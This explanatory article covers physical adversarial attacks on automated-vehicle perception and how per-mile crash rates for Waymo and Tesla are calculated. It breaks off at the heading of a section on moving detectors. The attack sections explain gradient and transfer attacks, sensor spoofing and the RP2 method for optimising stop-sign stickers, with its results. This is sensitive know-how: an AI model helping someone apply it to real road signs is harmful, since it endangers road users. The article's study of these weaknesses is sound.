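# Physical attacks on self-driving perception, and what safety records measured in miles can show

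## How an automated vehicle sees the road, and how it can be deceived

An automated vehicle's perception software turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a description of the road, signs and other road users, many times a second. The vehicle steers and brakes according to this description. Perception makes mistakes on its own, and since the late 2010s security researchers have shown that people can also cause them on purpose. In a physical adversarial attack, someone deliberately changes the physical scene, or the signals reaching a sensor, to make perception err.

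Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) through June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Yet researchers have used a few stickers to make sign-recognition models, of the general kind that such cars rely on, misread a stop sign. Whether the two findings conflict depends on how much a misread image affects the rest of the vehicle's system, and on what situations the cars encountered over those miles.

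### One stop sign, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign. Its camera records the light reflected from the sign as a grid of coloured pixels. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to each point they strike. These points form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud, in which the sign appears as a flat plate on a pole. Radar works similarly with radio waves. It gives less detail than lidar, but it also measures speed and works through rain and fog. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using lidar for geometry, radar for velocity, and cameras for reading street signs and the colours of traffic lights. The car therefore depends almost entirely on the camera to read the word STOP, because the lidar points show where the plate is but little of the printing on it.

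A neural network, a program with millions of internal numbers tuned on labelled examples, then draws boxes around the objects in the image and gives each a label and a confidence score. Most sticker attacks target this step, called detection.

An automated vehicle rarely relies on a single image. If a sign becomes legible at 60 metres and the car takes about four and a half seconds to reach it, a camera that takes ten pictures a second captures some 45 on the way. A tracker links the detections from one picture to the next. It typically starts a track once several detections agree, and keeps the track through a few missed detections. In an example from Waymo (2021), the system keeps an entry for a car that disappears behind a truck on a freeway, although no sensor can detect it. Tracking hinders an attacker because a single misread frame tends to have no effect, but it also helps because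 the tracker maintains a false object once it has a track. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, includes both effects in its rules for how errors spread through a vehicle.

Fusion combines data from the sensors. In an example from Waymo's 2021 account, the camera image contains a stop sign, but the lidar points from the same direction show a shop window or the back of a bus, so the system can treat the sign as a reflection or an advertisement. This is a good check against an appearing attack, which makes the system report something that is not there. A hiding attack makes the system miss something that is there. Lidar offers less protection when the hidden object is a road sign, because a bare plate at the roadside could carry any message. It is more useful for detecting a hidden pedestrian, because it measures the shape of the body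 directly, whatever the camera network outputs.

Waymo's cars also use a detailed map, which the company builds by driving the streets before it opens service in an area. According to Waymo (2020), the map includes stop signs and speed limits. The car works out its position on the map and compares the map with live sensor data, so a sticker on a mapped sign corrupts only one of two sources. A temporary stop sign is not on the map until it is added, and until then the car depends almost entirely on its camera to recognize the sign. Live perception can also override the map. In the 2020 post, Waymo describes this for road closures and construction zones but gives no rule for a sign that is on the map and that the camera misses.

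Other software uses the combined description to predict where other road users will go and to plan a trajectory, in this case a smooth stop at the line. The control system turns the trajectory into braking and steering. Waymo adds a separate layer that checks every planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This layer should catch a plan to drive through a stop sign that the system has registered. It is less clear that it would catch a sign missing from the description. In the architecture that Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes, the component that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and the trajectories and signals depend on the same perception.

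A sticker can fool the recognition model on single images, which is model-level success, without changing what the whole vehicle reports or does, which would be system-level success. Zhang and colleagues base their survey on the premise that an error at the sensor matters only if it survives fusion and the later stages.

Not all real systems keep these stages separate. Waymo once had separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and has since merged such modules into fewer, larger models, though explicit representations of objects still pass between the parts of the system. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as going further, with "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar. Zhang and colleagues leave end-to-end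 designs out of their survey, so their findings about where errors stop propagating apply to modular systems. The design alone does not show whether a misread sign would matter more in an end-to-end network, because there may be fewer separate checks to catch it, or less, because the network may draw on the whole scene.

### Supervised and driverless vehicles

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, distinguishes Level 2 driver assistance from automated driving systems. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must remain fully engaged. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) is designed to perform the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without a driver's involvement.

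Tesla's Autopilot, the target of several well-known attack experiments, is a driver-assistance system. Tesla discontinued it as a standalone product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Owners can still pay for a more capable system. Its manual page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes a model of the car's surroundings that software builds from cameras, and requires the driver to be fully attentive. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that this requirement still applied in late November.

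Tesla also operates driverless taxis. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, counted six US metropolitan areas with its Robotaxi service in October, though the cars in the San Francisco Bay Area carry a safety driver. Tesla announced in December that these taxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the figure included supervised driving.

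Supervised miles and driverless miles are evidence about different things. If the software misses a stop sign and the person at the wheel brakes, no crash is recorded, so the safety record reflects the software and the driver together. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to make that correction, so its record reflects the system alone. Attack results also depend on the vehicle tested. A trick that works on a Tesla has fooled a car that relies on cameras and has a human as backup. That result doesn't show that the trick would work against Waymo's lidar and map, and Waymo's miles are not evidence about Teslas. Part of the apparent conflict between sticker attacks and crash statistics comes from comparing an experiment on one vehicle with the mileage of another.

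### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within set limits, so as to make a model's error as large as possible. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, treat the search for one as a constrained maximisation. In common notation it reads

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon .$$

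Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, $y$ is its correct label and $f$ is the model. The attacker picks the change $\delta$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. The condition on the right keeps the change small. With $p=\infty$, for instance, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign. For a targeted attack, the attacker adjusts the loss to match.

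The usual method is to compute the gradient of the loss, which shows the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases the error. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel in that direction in a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the image back inside the limits after each one.

On a road, an attacker ordinarily cannot edit pixels. They can put something on the sign, but they do not control the rest of the image. Instead of staying within the limit $\varepsilon$, the change has to fit on the sign, use printable colours and perhaps pass for graffiti. The same pattern also has to work throughout the car's approach, as the viewing angle changes, shadows cross the sign and the camera adjusts its exposure. A sign appears ten times as wide at 6 metres as at 60, so fine detail that works close up may be lost to blur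 at the distance where the car should begin to brake.

A pattern tuned to one photograph may well fail on the next. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, maximises the average loss over many simulated views, at different sizes, angles and brightnesses, instead of the loss on one image. Yan and Yin list about fifty methods, mostly digital, and this is one of only two they mark as physical attacks. Making a pattern more robust usually means making it larger and more visible.

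An attacker can also use sensor spoofing, which leaves the sign unaltered and sends a sensor false signals that it processes as real measurements. The power, timing and aim of those signals limit what the attacker can do.

### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient requires access to the model itself. An attack that uses full knowledge of the target's internals is called a white-box attack. Companies do not normally publish the models in their cars, so an outsider would have to extract one from a vehicle or get it from an insider.

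In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but may be able to test inputs and observe the results. Yan and Yin distinguish the case where the model returns confidence scores, which show whether a change is helping, from the harder case where it returns only a label. Testing a car may mean driving it past a sign and watching how it responds. An attacker can buy a Tesla and repeat this on private land as many times as needed. Repeated private testing is much harder with a Waymo because the company operates its cars as a ride-hailing service.

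In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the pattern on their own model and then uses it against someone else's, without rehearsing on the target. This can work because models that learn from similar data often share weaknesses, but success on the substitute does not guarantee success on the target. A white-box result indicates what a well-informed attacker could achieve, and may greatly overstate the danger from an attacker without that knowledge. A failed transfer attack shows only that one pattern did not carry over, and an attacker with access to the real model might still succeed.

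### Random faults, rare situations and chosen inputs

Perception can go wrong without an attacker. Random faults, such as a loose cable or a dead camera pixel, occur without regard to what would confuse the model most. Other errors come from rare natural situations. Waymo's mapping crews found hundreds of shop mannequins on the pavements of Los Angeles' Fashion District, where a perception system might mistake them for pedestrians about to cross. The company's other examples include a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane and the stop sign on the back of a bus. Nobody arranged these scenes to deceive a car, and they occur at their natural rate. Waymo (2026) observes that a fleet driving millions of miles a week will regularly meet one-in-a-million events, and its engineers can then train the system on them.

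An attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail. The result may look much like something found on the road by chance, since a picture of a stop sign on a bus could be part of an advertisement or put there to deceive a car. But the search can make a small change far more effective than a random one of the same size. Suppose that for small changes a model's score for "stop sign" behaves like a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with every weight of the same size $w$. The fast gradient sign method relies on this kind of linear approximation. Noise that randomly raises or lowers each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the score by about $\varepsilon w\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can shift it by $\varepsilon w n$. With 10,000 pixel values, the chosen change shifts the score a hundred times as far, although each pixel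 value changes by the same amount. The factor of a hundred is only an illustration, because real networks are not linear and stickers are not pixel noise. The more general reason for the gap is that random disturbances seldom line up with a model's weaknesses, while an attacker searches for ones that do.

City stop signs collect dirt, band stickers and graffiti, so a fleet that passes thousands of them safely has gathered evidence about these conditions, but much less about a pattern that someone has optimised against its model. How often such a pattern appears depends on people's decisions, which can change suddenly. Low crash rates and successful sticker attacks can both be genuine, because a crash rate counts failures in proportion to how often their causes occur. If hardly anyone attacks the cars, even a weakness that an attacker could exploit every time would barely affect the rate.

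## How a crash rate per mile is calculated

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity divided by the miles driven, usually given per million miles. Analysts compare it with a human benchmark, the rate at which human drivers have crashes of the same severity. Published rates differ mainly because analysts include different crashes and miles, and these choices can change a result more than chance does.

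### Counts, chance and zero crashes

Suppose a fleet has $x$ crashes in $N$ miles. The estimated rate is $x/N$, but the same fleet could drive another $N$ miles in the same conditions and have a few more crashes, or a few fewer. Analysts usually describe this variation with the Poisson distribution. If the true rate is $\lambda$ crashes per mile, the probability of exactly $k$ crashes is

$$P(k)=\frac{(\lambda N)^k\,e^{-\lambda N}}{k!}.$$

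The formula assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of $x$ or more crashes. The upper end is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of $x$ or fewer. With 100 crashes, the interval covers expected counts from 81 to 122, about a fifth either way. With three crashes, it covers 0.6 to 8.8. The relative precision therefore depends on the number of crashes, regardless of the mileage.

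A fleet with no crashes has an estimated rate of zero, which is hardly believable as a true rate. The useful quantity here is the highest rate that the record leaves plausible. With $k=0$ the formula reduces to $e^{-\lambda N}$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

Ten million miles without a serious crash are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.3 per million miles, but not that it is any lower.

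In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, used this reasoning to ask how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Road deaths in the United States stood at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. If $F$ is the chance of a death in any one mile and $C$ is the confidence required, the number of miles without a death must be at least

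$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million}.$$

The shortcut $3/F$ gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. A single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, rather than just bound it. That requires 96 deaths, which at this rate would take about 8.8 billion miles.

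RAND's 2016 report "Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not establish safety against fatal crashes by test driving before release. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time. Establishing safety against more common events takes far less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough. Today's comparisons therefore use injuries and airbag deployments, which are frequent enough to count.

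### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. It takes its crash counts from reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Over 271.3 million rider-only miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (841 fewer), 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed (357 fewer), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer). These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

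The two injury figures are based on very different numbers of crashes. Waymo's rate for crashes causing injuries of any severity is 0.67 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The Poisson interval around 183 corresponds to a reduction of between 79% and 85%. For serious injuries, the count must be three crashes, against about 58 expected, because no other whole number fits both the published reduction of 94.82% and the published difference of 55 crashes.

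Three crashes give a range of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or roughly 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. If the human benchmark is exact, the reduction is between 85% and 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end. Treating the benchmark as exact does little harm, because it is based on so many crashes that nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's small count. A fourth serious crash alone would have lowered the headline reduction from 95% to 93%.

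The same arithmetic can be applied to each city, using the published rates and percentages.

| City | Rider-only miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes | Expected at the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 9.5 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 32.6 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 |

Waymo lists a reduction of 100% for each of the last three cities, but having no serious crashes is stronger evidence in Los Angeles than in Atlanta. In Los Angeles the $3/N$ bound is 0.045 per million miles, well below the benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta the bound is 0.35, above the benchmark of 0.22. A fleet that had serious crashes at the same rate as local drivers would have about a 15% chance of driving Waymo's Atlanta miles without one. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) still left Atlanta out of its pooled comparison because the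 mileage was too small.

The interval also does not account for missing police reports. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury. If it cannot obtain the report in time for publication, it marks the crash as "unknown" for this category. With a count of three, one or two such crashes could noticeably change the rate if they turned out to be serious.

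### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and from official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties it serves. Both cover passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo leaves freeways out because its own freeway mileage is still limited, so the published reductions are not evidence about freeway driving.

The rate counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. An automated fleet normally contributes only one of the vehicles in a collision, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

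A city average would also be misleading, because taxis spend much of their time in dense districts where everyone crashes more. Waymo therefore reweights the benchmark by where its cars drive:

$$b=\sum_i w_i\,b_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the human crash rate in area $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. The ordinary city average is three. If a taxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its benchmark is five. A fleet with three crashes per million miles would look no better than average under the first benchmark and 40% better under the second.

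This adjustment is reasonable, and it indirectly matches many conditions because both sets of drivers use the same streets. It does not correct for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars, the benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

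Police records also miss many human crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without the correction, the benchmark of 3.77 would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, where human drivers probably also report less completely than Waymo does, so those two comparisons are more likely to understate the reduction.

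Waymo also removes some of its own crashes to match the police data. It leaves out crashes in which its vehicle was properly parked and those in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle allegedly contributed. For example, if a Waymo brakes without cause and the car behind swerves and hits a third car, the crash does not count, though it would if the car behind hit the Waymo. Police data omit non-contact vehicles for human drivers too, so the rule is consistent, but the published rate misses one way in which a mistaken stop could hurt someone.

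The benchmark includes everyone who drives, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo defends this as the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety. It also points to an insurance study it wrote with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which included a stricter comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. The stricter comparison accounts for the age of the cars but still includes drunk and distracted drivers.

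### Pooled software releases

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software and several generations of hardware. Waymo pools them because dividing the data would leave too few crashes in each group. It notes that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown, and that researchers also pool different systems when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking.

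Pooling limits what the rate can show about the software in use today. At the overall serious-injury benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, a new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash before its own record showed that it beat human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, but the next release might arrive before the fleet reaches that total. If an update introduced a new weakness, the pooled rate would be slow to reflect it, because earlier versions drove most of the miles. Waymo relies on a separate safety case, rather than the rate, to approve releases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

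### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) allowed for unreported crashes by counting only the automated vehicles' crashes that they judged a person would have reported to the police, rather than by inflating the human figures.

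The three researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not crashes, such as a car being struck by a parking gate. For the remaining 736, they read the company's written account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the door. They always counted an airbag deployment, but generally did not count a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.

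They judged 159 crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, based on 222 billion miles of driving. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

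The result depends heavily on the judgement about reporting, which people made from short and often redacted narratives. If Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in the sample, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, about 80% above the human figure. If they had counted only the 25 they were confident about, it would have been 88% below. Neither alternative is sensible, since the first compares light scrapes with police-reported crashes and the second leaves out every doubtful case, which favours Waymo.

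Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the records. Such signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, which supports the coding. The injury results depend less on judgements about minor damage than the results for reportable crashes do. Driverless Waymo cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, or 72% fewer if all seven crashes with unknown injuries are added to Waymo's count.

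Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes in about 555,000 miles. A Poisson interval for two crashes over that distance runs from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the Austin fleet could be very safe or very unsafe.

The human crash rate for San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues took theirs from the whole urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other nearby places, although Waymo drove mostly within the city. They found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for underreporting accounts for a factor of about one and a half. Much of the rest presumably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on the denser streets where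 its cars operate. The Institute's broader area therefore probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. Still, both methods put Waymo's injury rate in the city below the human rate, by 76% and 90%.

The comparison with human drivers also varies by type of crash. Driverless Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, though the confidence interval for that figure barely includes no difference. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse.

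Teoh and colleagues also note that the human mileage estimates for Phoenix and San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error, though their checks suggested that this did not alter the conclusions. The results apply only to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage. The researchers judged the crashes independently but relied on Waymo's own mileage figures to calculate its crash rate. They call their method unsustainable because people cannot keep reading every crash narrative as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Institute's president, David Harkey, said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

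### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately. It says it has not driven enough miles in its cities to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, even though its total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. That figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it is based on a national average that includes freeways, motorcycles and lorries.

Human drivers in the Institute's study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 times per million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about six involvements. A fleet could have at most one over that distance for its rate to be significantly lower. These numbers are rough because Waymo's streets may be more or less deadly than the wider urban areas. Even after hundreds of millions of miles, the evidence on deaths is thin. Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal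 crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are evidence of how the software handles known situations, and their weight depends on how realistic the simulations are.

### Empty cars

A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody in it who can be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In the Institute's study, the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 counted crashes, or 48%. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo was occupied. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias in the injury rate, though they accept that exposing fewer people to injury may also be a real benefit.

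Waymo replies that it counts an injury to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It also points to airbags, which deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is 82%, the same as for injury crashes. This is a good reply because the airbag result should be much weaker if empty seats explained most of the injury result. But it does not remove the bias altogether. In the Institute's data, the reduction was 68% for all police-reportable crashes and 81% for injury crashes, and empty cars could explain part of that gap.

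Empty driving also adds traffic. The Institute's researchers warn that this could reduce or even reverse the public benefit, because a rate per mile doesn't reflect how many miles are driven. Waymo answers that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the gain, which it considers unrealistic. That calculation is doubtful. If robotaxis crash 82% less often per mile, they could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace before crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a train journey replaces no human driving, so every mile adds some risk of a crash. The net effect depends on what passengers would have done otherwise, which a crash rate doesn't measure.

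### Tesla, and miles without a comparable crash count

Kothari reported 10 million autonomous miles for Tesla's Robotaxi service, but that figure is only the denominator of a crash rate. Even with no serious crashes in those miles, the $3/N$ bound would be 0.3 per million, above Waymo's overall human benchmark of 0.21. Ten million miles are therefore too few to show an advantage in serious injuries. They could be enough to show one in injuries of any severity, but that would require a crash count and a benchmark for the same streets. Tesla would also have to separate out any supervised miles in the total.

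The crash count is uncertain for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, including Teslas. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch, and some cars record little about whether the system was on. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than a competitor simply because it knows about more of them. Companies must report a driver-assistance crash only if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or anyone else outside a car. For fully automated systems, they must also report many crashes that only damage property, so crash rates based on these reports are not comparable between the two kinds of system.

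The federal order does not require any company to report its mileage. NHTSA rejected requests to add a mileage requirement in a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It said it designed the order as an early-warning tool for finding safety defects, not for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. The agency is planning a rulemaking to make the order a permanent regulation, which could lead it to reconsider mileage reporting.

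### What counts as a crash

The definition of a crash determines whether these statistics include deliberately caused collisions. The main American reference, the Association of Transportation Safety Information Professionals' *Manual on Classification of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (ANSI D16.1, 2017), defines a crash as an "unstabilized situation" that includes at least one occurrence of injury or damage. An unstabilized situation is a set of events outside human control that begins when someone loses control and ends when someone regains it or everything has come to rest. The definition excludes events that result from deliberate intent.

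Deliberate intent applies when a person acts to cause the event or deliberately fails to take sensible steps to prevent it. The manual's examples are a driver who runs down a pedestrian on purpose, rams another car or drives into a wall to commit suicide. It makes an exception for injury or damage beyond what the person intended. Harm that goes further than anyone could reasonably have expected from the act counts as a crash unless there is clear evidence to the contrary.

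None of the manual's examples involves deceiving an automated car, but its general wording can be applied to such cases. If someone alters a stop sign to cause a collision and one follows, the harm is intended, so the event is not a crash under the standard. If a prankster only wants to see the car behave oddly and a cyclist is hurt, the injury goes beyond what the prankster intended, so the event counts as a crash. If nobody notices the alteration, the police have no reason to suspect intent and will presumably record an ordinary crash. The standard would therefore exclude the clearest attacks from the statistics but include those that cause unintended harm or go undiscovered.

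Official datasets may not all follow this rule. The standard is voluntary, and state laws and city ordinances determine which crashes people must report. Its drafting committee tried to keep it consistent with the Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria, the national guidelines for state crash data, but an officer filling in a form may not follow either document. Any effect on the human benchmark is probably small, because deliberate collisions are likely to be a tiny share of all crashes.

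By contrast, the federal order for automated vehicles, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The definition also covers a vehicle that allegedly contributed to a collision between others, for instance by braking. A company must report a qualifying crash, even one that is only alleged, if its automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Because the definition has no exception for deliberate acts, the company would have to report a crash in which a sticker attack led to an injury or someone rammed a robotaxi on purpose. NHTSA kept this definition in 2026 because it is broad and leaves companies few subjective decisions.

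As a result, Waymo's crash count can include deliberate acts that the human benchmark may leave out. Waymo's published criteria do not exclude a crash because someone caused it on purpose. This makes Waymo look slightly worse in the comparisons of injuries and airbag deployments. The effect on the serious-injury comparison is less certain, because that category depends on police reports. If officers treated an attack as a crime and did not code the injuries as they would for a crash, Waymo might have to list the case as unknown.

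Since June 2025, the order has also exempted collisions in which another vehicle hit the company's and the damage was $1,000 or less, unless they meet one of the more serious criteria, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment. Commenters asked NHTSA to also require reports of near misses and successful automated interventions, but the agency declined because of the extra work for companies. If an altered sign sends a car through an empty junction and it hits nothing, the company does not have to report it under the order, and the crash rate stays the same.

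## Stickers and printed patterns on traffic signs

Traffic signs are an obvious target for a physical adversarial attack because they stand unguarded beside the road and a car needs its camera to read them. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly fooled sign-recognition models with stickers and posters, usually by filming a sign and then running the video through a model. Tests on cars that people can buy are rarer. In the largest, most of the published attacks had no effect, though two worked every time on one car.

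### The RP2 stop-sign attack

In the best-known attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which made a recognition model label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which they presented at a computer vision conference in 2018.

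RP2 searches for a change $\delta$ to the sign's appearance that minimises

$$\lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}(M\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big].$$

The last term, which matters most, is the average ($\mathbb{E}$) of the loss $J$ over many photographs $x_i$ of the sign. The loss shrinks as the output of the model $f$ approaches $y^*$, the label the attacker wants. The team took photographs at different distances, angles and light levels, and made further versions by cropping them and changing their brightness. $T_i$ shifts and turns the pattern to match the sign in each photograph. This method is close to expectation over transformation, but it includes real photographs because simulated views can miss physical effects.

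$M$ is the mask, a grid of ones where the stickers go and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $\delta$ by $M$ removes every change outside the stickers. To decide where to put the stickers, the team first let the change cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured altering few pixels. The changes were concentrated in the areas where the model was most sensitive. The team then placed the mask over those areas, shaped it to look like graffiti, and ran the search again.

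The other two terms keep the pattern small and printable. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. NPS, the non-printability score, takes each colour in the pattern, multiplies together its distances from all the colours a printer can produce, and adds up the results. A colour the printer can match exactly adds zero to the score.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers, models that label pictures of single signs. They had built both themselves, so the attack was white-box. One was a small network that distinguished 17 kinds of American sign and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and reached 95.7% accuracy.

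In the laboratory, the team photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. With the abstract black and white stickers, the American model classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs, though often by a narrow margin. At 5 feet and 15 degrees, for example, it assigned 39% confidence to 45 mph and 30% to "stop". Graffiti-style stickers with the words LOVE and HATE produced the intended label in 10 of the 15 photographs, and all five failures were at 5 or 10 feet. The German-trained model classified a stop sign with abstract stickers as a speed limit of 80 in 12 of the 15.

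For the drive-by tests, the team fixed a smartphone to a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove past at up to 20 mph. They cropped every tenth frame to show just the sign and ran the classifiers on the crops. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of frames on the American model and 87.5% on the German-trained one. The American model labelled an unaltered sign correctly in every frame.

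The car in these tests was not automated. It only carried the phone and did not respond to the sign. Some news reports have missed this. For example, ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* says the stickers made an automated car drive off when it should have stayed still.

The team also cropped each image by hand, so the classifier always received a neatly framed sign. With rougher, partly random crops, the stickers still caused errors in 90% of cases on the American model and 100% on the German-trained one, but they produced the intended label in only 70% and 60%, respectively. This dependence on cropping became the main point of dispute.

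### The dispute over moving detectors

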